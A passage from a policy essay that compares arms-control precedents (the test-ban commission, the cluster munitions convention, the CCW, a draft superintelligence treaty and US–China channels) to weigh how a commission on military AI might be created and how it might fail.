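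#### The test ban's preparatory commission

The CTBT also faced a veto when India blocked the finished text in Geneva in August 1996. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ten weeks later, the signatories set up the preparatory commission in Vienna.

The commission has worked for thirty years without a treaty in force. More than 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories are operating, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The United States and China contribute to its budget and take part in its meetings, although neither has ratified the treaty. Russia stayed in the commission after withdrawing its ratification in 2023. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site without the elected council.

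A commission for military AI could begin in the same way. Once states had signed a treaty, a provisional secretariat could train inspectors, test the sealed recorders on drones and agree on a format for review certificates while parliaments decided whether to ratify it.

Two differences make the precedent less encouraging for military AI. The test ban's monitoring stations can detect an explosion on the other side of the world, so the commission learns a great deal without entering the country where it happened. A drone that chooses its own target gives off no such signal, and a provisional secretariat would know only what the signatories chose to show it. The second difference is political. In 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers wanted the treaty and India opposed it. Now two of the strongest military powers are opposed, and a vote in the UN General Assembly would not give them a reason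 to sign.

#### The forum on the laws of war

Switzerland and the ICRC tried to set up a much more modest arrangement for the Geneva Conventions, which have no regular meeting where their parties discuss compliance. After a conference of states and Red Cross societies asked for ideas in 2011, the two consulted more than 140 governments over four years. They proposed an annual meeting where states would discuss common problems and report on their own practice. Attendance would be voluntary, its results would not be binding, and it would not examine individual violations.

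States declined to create the proposed meeting in December 2015. They agreed to continue consensus-based talks on how to improve respect for the law, which ended in 2019 without a new forum. Russia was among the leading opponents. Some governments feared that any such meeting would be used for political accusations, however carefully its founders wrote the rules.

This is probably the most relevant precedent of the three, because rules on military AI would mostly apply the same law to new machines. The sponsors had removed nearly every power that a government might object to, and the proposal still failed. If supporters of a military AI commission offer an equally weak body to win over Russia or the United States, they could end up with a powerless commission that still lacks those members, or with no commission at all.

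### A ready-made council for a different treaty

The fullest published model of a council for an AI treaty comes from people worried about superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has one draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian organisation behind the book, published another in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

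Both proposals would stop states and companies from training the most powerful models until someone could show that it was safe. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training at 10²⁴ calculations, tracks AI chips and checks what they are used for. The book suggests international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, while the later text sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16.

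The website's draft treaty has a council of 15 states and a dispute procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, ten states could pass a decision and six could block it. A council this small can meet overnight, which suits a treaty meant to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes. A commission that mostly examines weapons reviews and past attacks has less need for speed and more need for members from every region, since it will accuse governments of killing people unlawfully. A council closer in size to the OPCW's, which has 41 seats, looks better for that work.

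Review is more urgent under the superintelligence draft than it would be for most military rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI methods could undermine their limits. If a developer reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing, an unchanged cap will be ten times too high. The same advance would not weaken a rule that a human must approve each target.

The draft would barely affect military AI as armies use it now. Training a model for a drone can take about 1/4,000 of the calculations the cap allows. An army could keep every autonomous weapon it has and still comply. The treaty would cover a targeting system built on a future large model, but because of how the model was trained, not how the army used it. The draft is therefore more useful for its clauses on organs and disputes than for its rules. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for their agreement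 does not yet exist.

### Three routes to a commission

A commission on military AI could come from the consensus talks in Geneva, a treaty among willing states, or an agreement between the United States and China. The table's entries are inferences from the precedents.

| Route | Likely members | Realistic powers | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body under consensus | Most of the CCW's 128 parties, if the major powers agree | Annual meeting, national reports, voluntary consultation | One state blocks the text or the body's later decisions |
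| Treaty among willing states | Perhaps 60 to 100, without the United States, Russia and probably China | Elected council, inspections, published findings | The main users stay outside, and threatened members leave |
| US–China consultative commission | Two | Private talks, incident notices, perhaps exchanges of data | One side stops attending during a crisis |

#### Everyone, by consensus

The CCW has the right members, including China, India, Israel, Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States. It has also produced a preventive ban before, with a 1995 protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol.

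A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia can block rules that it would never have to follow. Supporters tolerate this because they hope that a power that helps write a protocol will later accept it. The record gives little support for that hope. The 2006 review conference failed to agree on a protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines despite five years of intensive work, as Austria's delegate complained, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

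States may be able to get round the veto within the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that if consensus fails, they can use a procedure in the treaty. Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority of the parties agree. That would take 65 of the 128, and most of the 98 states on the campaign's list are probably parties. But the conference has to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which delegates adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would therefore argue, with some justification, that the veto still applies.

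If this route succeeded, the resulting body would probably resemble the annual conference under the CCW's mines protocol, where parties exchange reports. Since Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", it would be surprising if it accepted a council that could send inspectors without the accused state's consent.

#### The willing, without the rest

Campaigners who have given up on the CCW usually cite cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, as a precedent. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban on these weapons, so on the last day Norway invited interested states to negotiate one elsewhere.

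Forty-six governments endorsed the goal of a treaty banning cluster munitions in Oslo in February 2007. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, eighteen months after Norway's invitation. The rules in Dublin allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, but the delegates did not need one. The convention entered into force in August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification. No single state could block it, because any thirty ratifications were enough. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by particular countries, and nine of them are now holding it up.

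By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had kept their promise to destroy all the stocks they had declared, almost 1.5 million munitions. But China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A paper for the 2026 review lists slower accession, the withdrawal and the "continued use, transfer, and production" of the weapons among the treaty's challenges (Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026)). An earlier paper describes increased use, transfer and production by states outside the treaty, with new casualties (Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026)).

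The treaty also has no commission. A party can ask another for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party must answer within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to a meeting of all the parties, but the treaty provides no inspectors. This has caused few problems, because the parties mostly wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway. Members of a treaty on military AI would keep using targeting software and at least some autonomous weapons, so they would need a stronger body.

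Willing states could afford a commission. The earlier estimate for a small one was €20 million to €47 million a year, or an average of €200,000 to €480,000 for each of 98 members. Most small states would pay far less than the average, and a few middle-sized economies would have to pay several million each to make up for the missing contributions of the United States, China and Japan. A parliament may still ask why it should fund inspectors who visit Austria and Brazil.

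There are three decent answers. First, some likely members develop or buy these weapons. Pakistan, which has armed drones, told the Geneva conference that its decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Second, a treaty could forbid its members to export parts to armies that refuse legal reviews, or to buy from manufacturers with a bad record. Third, it would affect joint operations. If Belgium, a NATO member, had to ask whether an allied strike followed rules on human control, American planners would have to give it some kind of answer.

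A stronger treaty can also make a weaker one harder to pass. In 2011 the United States, with support from China, India, Israel and Russia, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it because it would have legitimised weapons that the new convention prohibited. This was a mixed victory, because it left the major producers with no new limits. Supporters of an AI treaty could face the same choice in 2028 if the expert group produces a weak text.

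The General Assembly could mandate negotiations under its own rules, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. Negotiations begun in the Assembly would have more legitimacy than those convened by one government, but they would also include opponents who could slow them down.

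#### Washington and Beijing

The United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this agreement.

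A channel between the two governments could become a commission if they agreed in writing on what counts as an incident, how quickly each must reply, and when officials will meet even if nothing has happened. The Standing Consultative Commission met at least twice a year, which forced both sides to prepare answers. A useful first step might be for each government to promise to report within hours when one of its autonomous aircraft or vessels loses contact near the other's forces. This is an inference from the older commissions, and neither government has proposed it.

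Such a body would cover two of the states that matter most, and they could set it up without anyone else's agreement. They could use it to discuss matters that neither would raise in front of 126 other governments, such as the role of AI in warning of a nuclear attack. It would have no inspectors from a neutral country and probably no inspections. A third state whose citizens died in a strike would have no right to bring a complaint or even to learn what the two had said about it.

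The main danger is that talks stop when they are most needed. China and the United States have held regular meetings on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China cancelled them in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that works the same way would shut down in the kind of crisis in which a drone error could start a war. The governments could reduce this risk by giving the channel to duty officers, who would use it automatically, and by keeping it separate from the political dialogue, which leaders tend to suspend.

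These routes can be pursued at the same time. The expert group will meet until 2028 regardless, and two powers can set up a channel without anyone else's permission. Starting a treaty among willing states now would put some pressure on the Geneva talks, though it could also let Russia claim that its opponents had walked out. That risk seems worth taking, since the treaty's supporters have just made every concession they could think of and still failed to keep the word "negotiate".

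### The case for national rules

Some people would work on national rules, voluntary standards and military procurement instead. A strong argument for this is speed. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, two years before the CCW first met on the subject, and revised it in 2023. The directive required senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use. Fourteen years after the directive was issued, diplomats have not settled whether the text they are negotiating will be binding.

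National rules also give access to evidence that no foreign inspector will see. A military prosecutor can order an officer to testify, a parliamentary committee can delay a budget, and an auditor with the right clearance can read the source code. An army's contracts can require that a company's drone keep proper records before the company is paid. If a few large buyers do this together, their requirements become the industry's standard, and manufacturers may build the same recorder into the models they sell to everyone else.

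Voluntary commitments can spread such practices among allies. More than 50 states have endorsed a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The American working paper for Geneva makes a similar case for a document that states could apply immediately.

But a government can undo its own rules as quickly as it made them. In 2025 the Pentagon began cutting back offices it had created a few years earlier to reduce harm to civilians. Other states also have little reason to trust national inquiries. Iran, for example, has no procedure for demanding more information about the school in Minab than the Pentagon chooses to release. A voluntary standard does not help, because a state that breaks it does not have to explain itself to anyone.

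For the next several years, national rules will probably do more than any treaty to determine how armies use AI. They already apply to the armies with the most advanced systems, including some that would refuse to join a commission. They are weakest in disputes between states, where an outside body could add the most. A parliament could already require its army to conduct legal reviews, keep sealed engagement records and report incidents by a deadline, and a commission's inspectors could later use these measures instead of creating a new system.
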